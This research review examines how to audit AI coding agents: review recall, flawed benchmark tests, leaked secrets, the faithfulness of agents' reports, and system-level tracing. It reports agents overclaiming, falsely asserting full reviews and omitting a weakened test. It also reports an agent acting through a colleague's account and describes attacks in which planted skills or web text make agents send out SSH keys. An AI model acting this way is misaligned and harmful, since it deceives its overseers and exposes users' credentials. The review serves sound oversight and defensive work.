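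Developers reject many comments from automated reviewers. Lin and colleagues studied 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit and found that developers rejected 56.3% of them, according to a summary by Luo and colleagues. Some of the rejected comments were wrong, while others were redundant or outside the scope of the change.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the diff-only reviewer did not receive the task description, while every reviewer with trajectory information could learn the user's request from it. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing the request, which a human reviewer can usually read in the issue or pull request. The good result from messages alone is consistent with this explanation, though those messages also contain the agent's assumptions. A fairer comparison would have used a reviewer with the diff and the request but nothing else from the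 run.

The rise from 22.90% to 40.40% was measured on 51 comments, so it amounts to about nine more comments found. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the reference comments, reviewed the code and judged whether the reviews matched the reference comments. If it tends to overlook a certain kind of defect, that kind may be missing from both. Repeating the runs cannot correct an error they all share, though the results were similar across runs, at least for GPT-5.5's code in Copilot, where mean recall over three runs was 27.14% for the diff and 36.71% for the map.

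The study supports giving an organised account of the run to reviewers who already have a model to read it. A team can't use the study to predict what share of its defects will get past review.

### Tests that reject correct code and tests that accept wrong code

Passing tests can mislead in two ways, and they need separate treatment because a remedy for one can make the other worse.

| Error | What happens | Effect on a benchmark score |
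|---|---|---|
| The tests reject correct code | They require a detail that the task never mentioned | Too low |
| The tests accept wrong code | They leave some required behaviour unchecked | Too high |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is mainly about the first error. The company audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description did not mention. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

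For one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. An agent can solve the problem correctly but give its function a different name, and fail before any test runs.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited, a group chosen because faulty tests were likely. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, and any faults in the other 362 would raise the total. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so some passes may be partly due to memorization.

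The second error is the more dangerous one for an auditor, because it lets a defect through. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for it in 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, GPT-5.5 listed the requirements in the task, searched the code for violations and wrote new tests to demonstrate them. A new test *t* counted as a witness against the attempt only if it met three conditions:

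1. *t* checks something that the task requires.
2. The reference solution passes *t*.
3. The agent's code fails *t*.

A separate agent then judged whether the task required the behaviour. The first condition prevents a test from failing an agent merely for differing from the reference solution, and the second guards against a wrong expected answer.

In a language that supports assigning values to a list in reverse order, running `a[::-1] = a` on the list [1, 2, 3] should give [3, 2, 1]. If an agent's code for this assignment overwrites the list while still reading from it, the result is [1, 2, 1]. One attempt in the study had a mistake of this sort but passed because the official tests only assigned from a separate list. In another attempt, the task called for compressed data smaller than a given size. The agent cut the end off a valid compressed file until it was small enough, which left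 a file that no program could decompress. The tests checked only the file's length.

Yao and colleagues found a witness against 1,545 of the 4,487 attempts, or 34.4%. DeepSWE supplied well over half of the attempts, so it dominates that average, and the benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
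| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

OpenAI's February article recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Pro may be less affected by memorised answers, but on this evidence its tests accept more wrong code. The DeepSWE figure also affects the study of trajectories, which used the same benchmark's tests to decide which comments explained a failure. Many of the implementations that passed may have been faulty, and some of the 829 comments classed as "other" may describe defects as serious as those in the 51.

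The rates depend on how strictly one reads a task. In a less resource-intensive version of the method, Yao and colleagues took each new test that had exposed one attempt and ran it on all the other attempts at the same task. This raised the share of DeepSWE passes with a violation to 64.0%, but across the three benchmarks where they tried it, the full audit agreed with only about half of these findings. They attribute the disagreement mainly to tasks that imply a requirement without stating it. Adding tests catches more wrong code but risks enforcing requirements the user never asked for.

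### Whether a maintainer would accept it

METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, judged agents' code by the standard it has to meet in practice, which is review by a project's maintainers. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents without knowing who had written them. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier.

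The maintainers accepted 68% of the human fixes. METR treated that as the highest score anyone could expect and scaled the agents' results to it, so an acceptance rate of 34% would count as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the agents scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests.

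Some rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. This helps explain why METR's figure is so much higher than the 7.6% that Yao and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The studies also used different models. METR's newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Yao's group used GPT-5.6 Sol on that benchmark. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work, because they had only one attempt and, unlike human contributors, no feedback to respond to. Still, a patch can pass the tests and do what the user asked but be unacceptable to the project's maintainers.

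METR also looked briefly for correct code that the tests had rejected and found it in one of 27 issues. This does not contradict OpenAI's much higher figure, which came from problems selected because a strong model kept failing them.

Reviewers use knowledge of the project that neither the tests nor the diff contain. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named a function, file or other item that already existed elsewhere in the project. In one, a reviewer pointed out that a different function was the more usual choice. The true share is probably higher, since the automatic matching missed many references, but not all of these comments are about defects. They were more likely in larger projects, and human pull requests showed a similar pattern.

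### Live secrets that passed without a warning

An access key is a useful test of review because there is little dispute about whether it belongs in the code. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala searched about 4,000 agent pull requests on GitHub for security problems, checking only lines added to sensitive files such as build configurations and shell scripts. Of 272 labelled secrets, 74 (27.2%) were genuine, live credentials. The rest were not, which is why pattern-matching scanners produce so many warnings that developers learn to dismiss.

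Only 14 of the 74 live secrets were flagged before the code was integrated, so 81.1% passed without a warning. According to the study's chart, all 14 warnings came from automated tools, such as Qodo and GitHub's security scanner. The same chart labels the other 60 secrets "silently removed", so the lack of a warning is weak evidence of whether reviewers noticed them. If someone removed them without comment, that person may have noticed them, and the failure would be one of reporting more than detection.

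People had introduced 67.6% of the live secrets, about 50 of the 74, even though these were agents' pull requests. An audit of only the agents' commits would therefore miss most of them. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) used a different method and found a similar tendency, with signs of hard-coded credentials in 0.9% of agent pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. The rate varied widely between agents, however, and was 3.3% for Claude Code.

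The search probably also missed some secrets, so the 74 it found are a lower limit for those pull requests. The two language models that flagged problems found 77.5% of those in a sample checked by people, and the search didn't cover ordinary source files.

Secrets are also an exception to the rule that a pull request has no effect until someone merges it. In a public repository, anyone can read a secret as soon as the agent or developer uploads the branch containing it. A reviewer who spots it later can keep it out of the main code, but the owner still has to replace it.

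A scanner can also flag changes that reviewers accept and find nothing in those that reviewers reject. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran the scanner Semgrep on agents' security-related changes. In the Codex changes that reviewers had accepted, Semgrep found 29 instances of path traversal, a flaw that can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, and 14 of another weakness. It found no problems in the Codex changes that reviewers had rejected, so they were apparently rejected for reasons Semgrep doesn't detect. Codex had the lowest share of flagged pull requests overall, and a scanner's finding may be harmless.

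### Repeating the audit, or asking another model

If one review misses a defect, another may find it. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had Claude Code write new versions of ten standard Linux programs from the manuals alone. A fresh agent audited each program against its manual, the first agent fixed the reported defects, and the cycle repeated until an audit found no more. Another series of audits looked for security defects.

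The audits found many defects. In `less`, a program for reading text files, targeted inputs exposed more than 200 uses of uninitialised memory. In the command shell `dash`, an auditing agent traced an infinite loop to a reset that the program skipped after certain errors. Later rounds often found defects that earlier ones had missed. One round fixed a resource leak in `less`, the next found three more leaks of the same type, and a later round found the last one.

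Four audits missed eleven command-line options that `less` accepted and stored but never used. The test suite missed them too, with 1,217 of 1,221 tests passing, because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option did anything.

The most striking case was `make`, which builds software from source code. It passed all the tests written by agents and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little more than a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages, including PostgreSQL and OpenSSL. Adding the missing features took about a week more. The tests and audits were all based on the same reading of the manual, so they could all miss features that reading had left out, whereas a real package needs whatever features its developers used.

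More rounds can also add errors. One audit of `grep` reported that the program should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, even though the manual says a negative limit means no limit. An agent made the change, and the next audit led to its reversal.

When Shafique and colleagues fed random inputs to both versions, the agents' programs were still typically as reliable as the established ones and often more so, although they were more likely to hang. The study is good evidence that an audit's approval can be wrong, but not of how often this happens, because it covered only ten programs, all of them well known and with unusually thorough manuals.

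A reviewer from a different company might have different blind spots. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude review Codex's answers and Codex review Claude's. In 8 of 20 pairs, the reviewer raised at least one point that would have improved the answer substantially. The sample is small, so the 95% interval is wide, from 19.1% to 63.9%. Claude raised such a point in 2 of its 10 reviews and Codex in 6 of its 10, but they reviewed different tasks, so these results are not a fair comparison of the two.

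The pilot is weak evidence about defects in code. An agent wrote the tasks, which involved analyzing an existing project without changing any files, and a Claude model decided which points mattered. The pilot also didn't include a second review by the same company's model for comparison, so the benefit may come from having a second review at all.

Its most useful finding is that a review reporting no problems may be incomplete. An earlier version of the software recorded a review as complete even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material, as long as it returned a plausible verdict. The software also accepted verdicts from reviewers whose program had crashed. An auditor who relies on a clean review should therefore keep evidence that the reviewer received all the material and finished normally.

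### When there is more code than time to read it

Someone has to spend time on each of these methods, at least to sort real problems from false alarms. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers working with coding agents, reports that people typically catch errors only when they inspect the output. In 41% of cases, the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

The available evidence on reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot pull request and a median wait of 12.6 hours for the first human review of a Claude Code pull request. The paper's review records cover only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of Copilot's, so neither figure is a reliable guide to agent pull requests in general. Farrag cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which the median pull request had no comments on specific lines, whether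 an agent or a person had written it, though many of those changes may have needed none.

Having models review the code does not clearly improve the review. Zhong and co-authors compared 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 projects across periods with human, AI-assisted and agentic review. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, agents' involvement was associated with faster decisions in some projects but not with better review.

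The number of changes that need reverting can grow while the revert rate, the share of merged changes that somebody later undoes, stays steady. Teams that take a steady rate as a sign that review is keeping up can miss this growth. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month and reverts 2% of them. If it adopts agents and merges 2,000 a month at the same revert rate, 40 changes a month need reverting instead of 20, and the number of people available to deal with them may not have grown. The steady rate does suggest that there hasn't been a sudden flood of changes that immediately break the product, since people tend to notice and revert those.

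The steady rate could also conceal a decline in quality. Put simply,

revert rate = share of changes with a defect × share of those defects that somebody notices × share of noticed defects that lead to a revert

If every noticed defect leads to a revert, a 2% revert rate could mean that 10% of changes are defective and people notice a fifth of the defects. It could equally mean that 16% are defective and people notice an eighth, as might happen if the same number of readers had twice as much code to review. Developers also fix many defects with a new change instead of a revert, and may not discover a security flaw for years. A steady merge rate is also inconclusive, because reviewers who stop reading carefully can keep approving the same share of changes.

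### What would settle the question

One way to estimate how many defects nobody found is to have two people or models review the same code separately. If the first finds *a* defects, the second finds *b*, and *m* are found by both, the total should be about *ab*/*m*. Figures from Luo and colleagues show how unreliable this estimate can be. For GPT-5.5's code reviewed in Codex, review with the map found 129 of the reference comments and review with the diff alone found 99, with 71 in common. The formula predicts a total of 180, but there were 355. It assumes that the two reviews are independent, but both are more likely to find the obvious defects. Some of the 355 may be spurious, but nearly half would have to be for the estimate to be right.

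A better study would take ordinary pull requests from agents and randomly assign each to one of three types of review: the diff and the user's request alone, those two plus an organised record of the run, or those two plus a second model's comments. Reviewers would have equal time. Separate judges would decide whether each comment was correct without knowing which type of review had produced it, so that the study could report precision as well as recall. Some of the changes should contain planted defects of known kinds, including test keys that look live and options that do nothing.

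The researchers would also have to follow the merged code for perhaps a year to trace later bugs and security reports back to the changes that caused them. They could then count the defects that every reviewer missed and compare the cost of each type of review with the damage it prevented.

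## Whether the agent's own report of its work can be trusted

Many developers read the agent's final message and little else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, cite interviews in which developers described overseeing agents through summaries and spot checks instead of full records. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that an agent resuming the work later may start from the earlier report, so a false claim that nobody questioned can become an assumption in later work.

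### False, unsupported and missing statements

In the login test, the agent correctly reports that all tests pass. If it had added that the application now refuses locked accounts, that would have been false, because the log shows the original test still failing after the source edits. A claim that customers can log in again on the live site would have been unsupported. It might be true, but the agent ran the tests only on its own machine, so nothing in the record establishes it.

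The report in the example misleads in a different way, by leaving out the weakened test, the migration and the upload. A reviewer therefore has no statement about them to check against the log, as there would be if the report had described them falsely. Someone also has to decide what the agent should have mentioned, because any summary leaves out most of what happened.

### Reports from ordinary sessions

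Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents, and took one report from each session that had one. After they removed messages that did not describe work, 435 reports remained. One author compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool results that came before it, and another verified the judgements. They called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support. The absence of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

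By this standard, 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. A later part of the study covers 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, and its accuracy figures imply that about 480 of those claims, or a fifth, were unfaithful. The share of reports is higher because the average report makes nearly six claims, and one unfaithful claim is enough to count it.

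The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the pull request used. Another reported that a fix was deployed and healthy when the service, though healthy, was still running the previous version. Such reports are hard to doubt because the tests and the health check were real. Users needed a median of three further messages to sort out a problem of this kind.

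The admitted cases came from an earlier and larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched 20,574 sessions for episodes of misalignment, which they define as breakdowns that become visible when a developer objects to or corrects the agent. They found 16,118 episodes, of which 22.58%, or about 3,640, involved inaccurate self-reporting. Even if each of these had occurred in a different session, they would cover less than 18% of sessions.

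The true rate of inaccurate reports could still be higher, because the count excludes errors the developer missed or fixed without comment. The sample of 435 reports did not depend on anyone complaining, which probably explains part of the difference. Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of episodes while the overall rate of episodes fell. Other problems may have declined faster, so this does not show that agents misreport their work more often than before.

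These studies are not independent, because more than a quarter of the sessions in the larger one came from SWE-chat. SWE-chat contains work in public repositories by developers who agreed to publish their logs, and Claude Code accounts for 82.9% of its sessions, so the results may not hold for private company projects or other agents.

### Reviews that skipped files

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) chose a task whose extent is easy to verify. They asked agents to review every file in a collection, for example to audit a billing service's security or vet a set of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the researchers did not break any tools. They tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, in 1,140 runs across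 five scenarios.

A file counted as read once a tool's output included one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some content from every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Incomplete, and the agent disclosed it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Incomplete, with the gap left unmentioned | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
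| Incomplete, but the agent claimed a full review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading. They make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs. The mix varied by model. Grok 4.6 claimed a full review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but left the gap unmentioned in 65.9%, so counting only false statements would have missed most of its misleading reports.

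The false claims also concealed missed defects. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen at least part of every file. Agents that disclosed an incomplete review missed more, 76.8%, but their readers knew that somebody should look again.

Requiring agents to delegate part of the work to subagents made complete reviews more common, but the remaining reports were still unreliable. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

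These rates describe demanding reviews, not coding work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections to require thoroughness, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They suspect that training rewards answers that look complete, but did not test this. After its o3 model made false claims, OpenAI began training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete runs, so the remedy apparently did not carry over to long reviews.

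### What a short report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much agents left out of their final reports in all the SWE-chat sessions that had both a report and a log. On average, the final report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. This figure is low mostly because reports are short, and a developer does not need to hear about every file the agent opened. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, each of which could count for only one action, so a typical report could have covered at most about 7% of the actions.

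They also found a subtler problem, which concerns the order of events. They reduced each plan *P*, log *L* and report *R* to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Then they compared how well the report fitted the plan and the log:

C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

repair = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but runs the tests before the edit. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps appear in that order in the plan, so C(R, P) is 1. They appear in the opposite order in the log, so C(R, L) is 0.5 and the repair score is 0.5. A positive score means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the logged work. In this example, a reader of the report would wrongly assume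 that the tests covered the edited code.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans. Part of this link may result from how the two are measured, because the measure of departure uses the same plans and logs as the score. The comparison also considers only the type of action, so it cannot show that a particular statement was false.

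Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tried to measure how much of the important information gets through. From the records of 37 repair tasks, a language model extracted facts about failures, progress, risks and decisions, and wrote 4,799 usable questions about them. It then tried to answer the questions from different material:

| Material | Share of questions answered correctly |
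|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the run | 92.7% |

In one Django task, the agent discovered that some sites could return a server error after a user changed a password and then visited from another device, but it did not convey this condition in its reports. Even for 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the gap between the final reports and the full record was 34.8 percentage points.

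The full record has an advantage here because the questions were written from it, and some of them concern details that few people would need. But the gap was about 36 points on the questions that two models both picked as relevant to supervising the work. Length explains only part of the gap, since the model scored roughly eight points higher with reports of about the same length rewritten from the full record. Human annotators attributed more than half of the gap to things that the agent had mentioned in too little detail.

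When the researchers asked the agent the questions directly, it answered 93.6% correctly. This suggests the simple precaution of asking the same questions after every run, such as which tests the agent changed and what it sent outside the machine. In the login test, those two questions would probably have exposed the weakened test and the upload. Asking which database the script connected to might not have helped, because the agent may not have known.

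### Where false reports are less common

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to build new agents, edit existing ones and improve the performance of others. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that delivered anything, the edited agent made a claim that the records contradicted in at least one of six test cases. These claims came from the edited agents when the researchers ran them, not from the coding agents that had done the editing. One edited agent, for example, reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, when the records showed that it had not applied the change at all.

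The coding agents' own final reports were more reliable. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building new agents and 3 of 19 on improving performance, or about 15% overall. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, although it had never run that version.

The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports in which the agent claimed to have finished and none of the 21 in which it acknowledged partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of success.

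Parikh (2026) found a still lower rate in some tests in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. He gave 14 combinations of model and harness a one-line instruction and a small repository containing a shortcut that made the job look finished. In 12 runs, most combinations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, while Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, each did so twice. Twelve runs are too few to rule out a fairly common fault, since an agent that did this a fifth of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

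Parikh counted other faults and got different results. He compared agents' final messages with their command logs to find runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, did not mention a destructive command, or said almost nothing about its edits. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs, Claude Code in 2, and most other agents in none. In another test, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never did.

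The studies' main rates look inconsistent until one sees what each of them counted:

| Study | What counted | Out of what | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | A gap that the agent denied or did not disclose | Incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one contradicted or unsupported claim | Sampled work reports | 37.2% |
| Tang and colleagues | Inaccurate reporting that a developer challenged | Episodes of misalignment | 22.6% |
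| Wang and colleagues (*AgentSWE*) | A claim that the records contradict | Coding agents' final reports | 14.8% |
| Parikh | A shortcut reported as a finished job | Runs on small tasks | 0 of 12 for most agents |

How often an agent's report is unreliable depends heavily on the task. An agent can finish a job in a small repository with little work, so its claim to have finished is usually true. A review of many files leaves more room for skipped work. The rate also depends on what a study counts as a fault, since a study that counts unsupported claims will find more faults than one that counts only contradicted claims. The 37% figure is the most relevant for a developer who wants to know how often an ordinary report contains something unreliable, though it leaves out omissions.

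### Matching claims to tool results

A person or program can check a report against the log by dividing the report into separate claims and comparing each one with the relevant tool calls and results. Evidence from another version or other conditions, such as the health check of the old service, does not count.

Simple rules can check some of the agent's claims against the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched a claim that named a file or command to the first log entry containing that name. They accepted a denial such as "I did not change the settings file" if no log entry touched the file. This second rule can miss changes that the log doesn't show. In the login test, it would accept "I did not touch the live database" because the logged command names only the migration script.

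The researchers used a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge claims that the rules could not settle. They then checked 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's answers. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but the researchers found support for only 36. Agreement was poor, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.185 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so they drew no conclusions from the model's count of unsupported claims. One claim that failed the hand check was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

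Yang and colleagues had much better results with a stronger model and more specific instructions. Their tool, FaithDetector, uses GPT-6 Astra to look for the kinds of error found in the admitted cases. They compared it with the same model when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 90.93% | 86.98% |
| The same model with a simple request | 78.75% | 59.71% |

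At these rates, FaithDetector caught about 420 unfaithful claims among the 2,356, missed about 60 and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones. It caught an agent that had claimed "infinite scroll" for a list with a "Load more" button, an error the simple request missed. In one false alarm, it flagged a claim that `npm install` had created a file. The file had not existed before the command, which normally creates it, but the agent had not checked for it afterwards.

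The test excluded claims that could not be confirmed or refuted from the record. Its reports came from the same collection as the admitted cases, but from different sessions. FaithDetector may be less accurate on other agents' reports. The researchers acknowledge that the test's labels could also contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

Like claim-to-evidence graphs, FaithDetector checks only what the agent claimed, so it would miss the migration and the upload. Parikh instead searches the log for destructive commands that the agent didn't mention, but this finds only commands that somebody has thought to list.

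### Reasons, intentions and understanding

Suppose the agent in the login test had written, "I changed the test because it was out of date." A reviewer can use the log to confirm that the agent changed the test, and when, but not why. The reviewer also cannot use a log to confirm that the agent meant to restore the test later, or that it believed the database was a test copy. A log can sometimes provide evidence against such statements. If the agent had read a settings file that identified the database as live, a reviewer would have good reason to doubt that it believed otherwise, but the log would still not show how that information affected its decision.

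Saved reasoning is no more reliable than the agent's other explanations, and it is often missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning entries in only 11.5% of sessions. The entries had a median length of 40 characters, so most were probably summaries. Smyth and colleagues compared only reported and recorded actions, so their results show that agents made false claims but not that they meant to deceive.

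An agent's explanation of why a program failed, by contrast, can be tested. In one of the admitted cases, an agent blamed a particular component for an application's missing sound, although no experiment had isolated that component. A controlled test could have supported or refuted the claim, and a log could have recorded the result. Other claims cannot be settled because the evidence is gone. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records did not show the state of the work at the time.

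### A study that could settle it

A better study would measure claims and omissions in the same reports. The researchers would record ordinary sessions with a logging system outside the agent's control. Before reading any reports, they would list the facts a report must include, such as unfinished requirements, weakened tests and changes outside the delivered files. Two people would then independently judge every claim and look for every required fact. Results per claim, per report and per session would allow comparison with earlier work, and a mix of short and long tasks would show how much task length matters.

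The study should also test how reports affect people's decisions. Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the work the same and comparing three reports on it, one overstated, one accurate and one too hesitant, to see whether automatic evaluators can tell them apart. Researchers could show the same reports to developers and count how often they accept faulty work or waste time rechecking sound work. Some developers should also see a detector's findings, to test whether these help them catch more errors or whether a lack of warnings makes them less likely to look for what the agent left out.

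## Whether the record shows everything the agent did

A reviewer can check an agent's report against the log only if the log contains the action that would contradict the report. In the login test, the log names the migration script but does not record what happened next in other programs. An auditor can trace those events using records made elsewhere, but each of those records has its own gaps.

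### Four places to take a record

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack hidden in a skill, a folder of instructions and helper scripts that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. The skill checks citations, but an attacker has added an instruction to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script starts another program, `curl`, which sends the user's private SSH keys (files that let their holder log in to other machines) to an outside server. The script then runs the normal citation check, so the user gets the expected result.

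| Where the record is taken | What it shows of the script | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's program | One command, which finished without an error | `curl`, the keys and the connection |
| The operating system | A shell starts `curl`, which opens a private key and connects to an outside address | The contents of the encrypted upload |
| The network boundary | The destination and, if a proxy can decrypt the traffic, the key itself | Which files the script read, and anything that stayed on the machine |
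| The receiving service | The key as it arrived | What happened on the user's machine |

The agent's program records tool calls, so everything inside one call appears as a single action. In one harmless run, the log had a single entry for code that contacted a citation database 35 times to look up seven titles. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes a method for tracing attacks through agents' logs that has the same limit, and suggests adding system-level records to recover what code did inside a call.

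A record made in the operating system is more detailed because programs must ask the kernel, the system's core, to start another program, open a file or connect to another machine. A monitor can record these requests, called system calls, for the agent and every process it starts. However, the recorded calls contain little information about content. The sequence in the table is strong evidence that `curl` uploaded the key, but a reader has to infer the upload from the order of events. AgentSpy leaves out most calls on files that are already open to keep its log manageable, so the log can show that a program opened a file but not how much it read.

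A proxy (a server that network traffic passes through) can supply some of the missing content, but only for traffic that goes through it. *Tether* (2026), which checks agents' actions against rules, uses both system call records and proxy logs because network system calls show only a numeric address, while proxy logs add the web address, headers and body of a request. It records the numeric address as well as the domain name, so a forged name cannot hide the real destination.

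The best record of the migration in the login test is in the database server. A system-call trace would show the script connecting to the server's address, but the server can log the command that deleted the column. Many database servers don't log every command unless somebody turns that on.

A service's log can also name the wrong person. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) describes a simulated session in which the user's login had stopped working, so the agent opened a pull request from a colleague's account. When the user objected, the agent used the colleague's account again to close it. The code host's log would list both actions under the colleague's name, and an auditor would need a record from the user's machine to correct the error.

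### What operating-system tracing finds

A raw trace is hard to interpret because it doesn't include the instruction that led to an action. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a tool that records two streams on the same machine. The tool records system events using eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the Linux kernel, and reads the agent's exchanges with the model after the encryption software has decrypted them. It connects the two streams by following the chain of parent and child processes, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching file names, addresses and commands that appear in both.

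In one test, hidden text on a web page led an agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37 and passed those to a language model, which identified the attack. The paper gives case studies like this one but no detection rate.

Bühler and colleagues measured how often AgentSpy's rules detected attacks. They chose one attack of each of five kinds and ran each five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. The rules raised an alert in 14 of those 18 runs (78% recall) and in none of the other 32. All four misses involved the same attack, in which a script added a malicious remote (an address to which Git can send code) to the project's Git settings. The rules permit changes inside the project's folder, and the agent never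 sent anything to that address during the run. The result is therefore better described as detecting four of the five attacks than as 78% recall.

King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the agent's record with the system-call trace on a much larger set of 4,047 sessions in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Each session included the user's prompt, the transcript, the list of available tools and a trace with about 3,500 events on average. They tested how well ten detectors could separate sessions with a successful attack from the rest. The scores below are averages over the detectors. Each score is the chance that a detector ranks a random session with a successful attack above a random session without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

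| Attack | Agent's record | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying credentials into a log | 0.586 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| Planting instructions in a document the agent retrieves | 0.906 | 0.703 | 0.927 |
| Steering the agent's preferences | 0.687 | 0.701 | 0.834 |

The copied credentials never appear in the transcript, so detectors that see only the transcript do little better than guessing. The planted instructions change what the agent writes but leave few distinctive system calls. Combining the transcript with the system-call record gave the highest score for 11 of the study's 12 kinds of attack.

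These scores do not measure how complete either record is, because King and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its effect appeared in the evidence they had captured. If an attack left no trace in either record, they would have counted it as harmless or left it out.

Detecting attacks requires good rules as well as a good trace. The default rules of Falco, an open-source monitor for servers, scored only 0.565 on these sessions. AgentSpy's security analysis also runs on Falco, but with its own rules for agents. The two studies used different attacks, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that running a standard server monitor with its default rules is not enough.

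Some ways of running agents are harder to trace. King and colleagues put each session in its own container, an isolated environment where every process descends from one starting point. They leave three cases for later work: agents started directly on shared machines, agents that were already running when the monitor started, and agents built into code editors or desktop applications. Many developers use agents of the last kind. Tracing by descent can also miss actions that an agent requests from a program that is already running, such as a job scheduler, because that program is not the agent's descendant.

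### What tracing costs

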